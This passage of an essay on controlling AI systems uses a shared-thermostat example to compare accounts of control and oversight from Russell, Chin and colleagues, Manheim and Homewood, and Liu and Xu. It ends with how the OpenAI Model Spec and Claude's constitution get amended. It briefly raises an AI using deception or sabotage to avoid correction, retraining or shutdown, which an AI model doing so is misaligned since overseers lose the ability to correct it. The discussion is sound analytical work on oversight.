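6a − 4(1 − a) = 10a − 4.

With a = 0.6, the score is again 2. But 0.6 is now a weight rather than a probability, so the couple and the nurse cannot supply it by answering honestly, whereas an honest answer from the tenant would have resolved the uncertainty in the first case. Asking them would serve no purpose for a thermostat that already has the weight in its program.

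Russell discusses conflicts between people in *Human Compatible* and is sympathetic to counting everyone's preferences equally. That is a respectable moral position, but the designer has to adopt it before the machine starts learning. A supporter of assistance games can also reply that the tenants could agree on a weight at a meeting and the thermostat could learn it. This would work as long as the tenants meet first and can meet again when they change their minds.

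### Control as setting and getting goals

In all these schemes, somebody chooses a purpose, and control is the means of achieving it. Chin and colleagues instead include the choice in control itself, which they define as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people do not control the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery they can win only by luck.

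They call whoever sets the goals the *entity* and whatever achieves them the *system*. In their example of an office kept within two degrees of 20 °C, the thermostat belongs to the system, and the person who chose the range is the entity. A company or a loose research community can also be an entity. To be in control, an entity needs four things:

- It can set goals, and reset or abandon them when they fail or stop being useful.
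- Its system has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has requisite variety. What counts is what it will do in practice, not only what it could do. A boiler that could heat the top floor doesn't help if its settings never allow full power.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned. A caretaker whose bonus depends on low gas use may work against a landlord who has promised warm flats.

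Keeping a worker's goals in line with the company's often conflicts with leaving the worker able to respond to events. A delivery company that dictates every turn of a driver's route keeps the driver's goals in line with its own, but makes the driver less able to respond to a closed road. Chin and colleagues add that a union gives drivers more room to act, so senior management sees it as a source of misalignment. The drivers presumably see it as a source of control. Chin and colleagues accept that control is always relative to someone. This is useful because it requires a writer to say who has control, for example that the landlord controls the heating and the nurse does not, rather than just that the heating is "under control".

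Chin and colleagues call the concepts of control that descend from Wiener "very technical and rigid", suited to a petrochemical plant but not to a national economy, though AI now affects both. They also object that existing definitions describe how to reach an outcome without connecting it to why anyone wants it. The first complaint is a little unfair to Wiener, who applied feedback to orders, signalmen and governments as well as to machines. The second is right, though their own account still takes its loop and its law of variety from cybernetics.

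Their definition requires goals to be attainable, with the awkward result that people can gain control by lowering their goals. If the couple give up on 22 °C and aim only to keep warm in bed, they set a goal and reach it every day. Chin and colleagues do count replacing a productive goal with an unproductive one as a loss of control, but then somebody has to judge which goals are productive.

The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues answer, reject the idea of control more thoroughly. They build on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that social systems continually reproduce themselves through their own operations. Watson and Brezovec call political systems "turbulent ecologies" and describe control as a collapsing "fantasy". For example, a landlord who starts charging for heat might expect tenants to close their windows but get a rent strike instead.

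Chin and colleagues reply that without the word "control" we can't distinguish people who can steer a system from people who can't. This is a good reply, because the landlord and the nurse both live with unpredictable neighbours, but only the landlord can change the dial. The remaining dispute is about how reliably rules and incentives produce the intended result. A bonus for punctual drivers probably works most of the time, while a government that tries to steer public debate has much less reason for confidence. Evidence from particular cases can settle this dispute better than a definition of "control" can.

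### Watching and the power to act

Suppose the landlord gives every tenant an app that shows the temperature in all the flats. The tenants can now see that the top floor is cold, but they still can't do anything about it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish the ability to see a problem from the ability to act on it because laws and standards for AI often confuse the two.

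*Control*, in their terms, takes place before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy. It detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight can also prevent a failure, but only by triggering a control. A bank that discovers a fraud a day late can often reverse the payment, so oversight may be enough. But carbon monoxide can kill tenants overnight, so a report the next morning would be too late to protect them.

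They place policy decisions under oversight, so they would count a tenants' vote to change the set point as oversight, whereas Chin and colleagues treat it as part of control. On either account, the vote has no effect unless someone with a key is required to carry it out. The critics' feedback channels likewise have no effect unless someone with the power to act on the feedback is required to do so.

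Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a human approves a decision the software has in effect already made, and is there only "to check a box". Other systems, such as a car's fuel injection, act too fast for anyone to intervene, a problem that worried Wiener. Supervisors also need to understand what they are watching. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, even its developers often can't tell what the effects will be.

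A good arrangement for oversight can also fail when people start using the system differently. A safety plan that relies on a passenger taking over a self-driving car in heavy rain fails when parents start sending their children to school alone in the car. Manheim and Homewood want developers to document, for each risk, who can intervene, what that depends on, how it might fail and when somebody will review it. They also say that developers alone cannot decide what counts as sufficient oversight, and that for some uses no existing method is sufficient.

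In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that humans should do more than supervise an AI system. They discuss "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, and argue that humans should define the system's central aims and have the final say on crucial choices. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis, for example, the system must let the doctor change it and then act on the change. This gives a human real power but doesn't specify which human. A locked thermostat that only the landlord can adjust would meet the requirement. Liu and Xu do say that a system's values should come from society's collective choices and not from programmers alone, which brings back the problem of how people who disagree should choose.

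### Amending the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both revise the documents that describe how their models should behave, and the two companies have consulted different outsiders.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has since issued dated versions, so outsiders can see what has changed. It has also invited public comments. In its August 2025 study, staff proposed amendments based on disagreements between participants' rankings and the document. The company adopted some, postponed others and declined a few.

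OpenAI also lets other people adjust a model's goals within limits. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A company that builds a product on the model can change many of the model's default behaviours, and users can change some of what the company leaves open. Neither can override the highest rules, which only OpenAI can amend.

When Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and that it expected to revise the document as its understanding improved. Consulting the models is unusual and may reveal unclear or contradictory passages. But it is a weak check on the values themselves. Anthropic trained those models, partly on its own earlier principles, so their approval partly reflects Anthropic's own opinion.

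Anthropic wants Claude to be able to object to an instruction and to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it does not want Claude to use deception or sabotage to avoid being corrected, retrained or shut down. If the people entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. The company justifies this by its legal responsibility for the model and does not claim any special wisdom.

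There is a practical case for letting the developer make urgent corrections. If a rule turns out to be dangerous, somebody has to be able to change it the same day, and the public needs to know whom to blame if nobody does. This does not justify giving the developer the final say over most amendments, which are not urgent. A customer who dislikes an amendment can switch to another company's model, but someone whose job application a model screens, or whose neighbour relies on its advice, may never have chosen a model at all.

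In Manheim and Homewood's terms, publishing these documents and inviting comments gives outsiders some oversight but very little control. OpenAI did not commit in advance to accepting its study participants' preferences, and Anthropic made no such commitment to its experts or to Claude.
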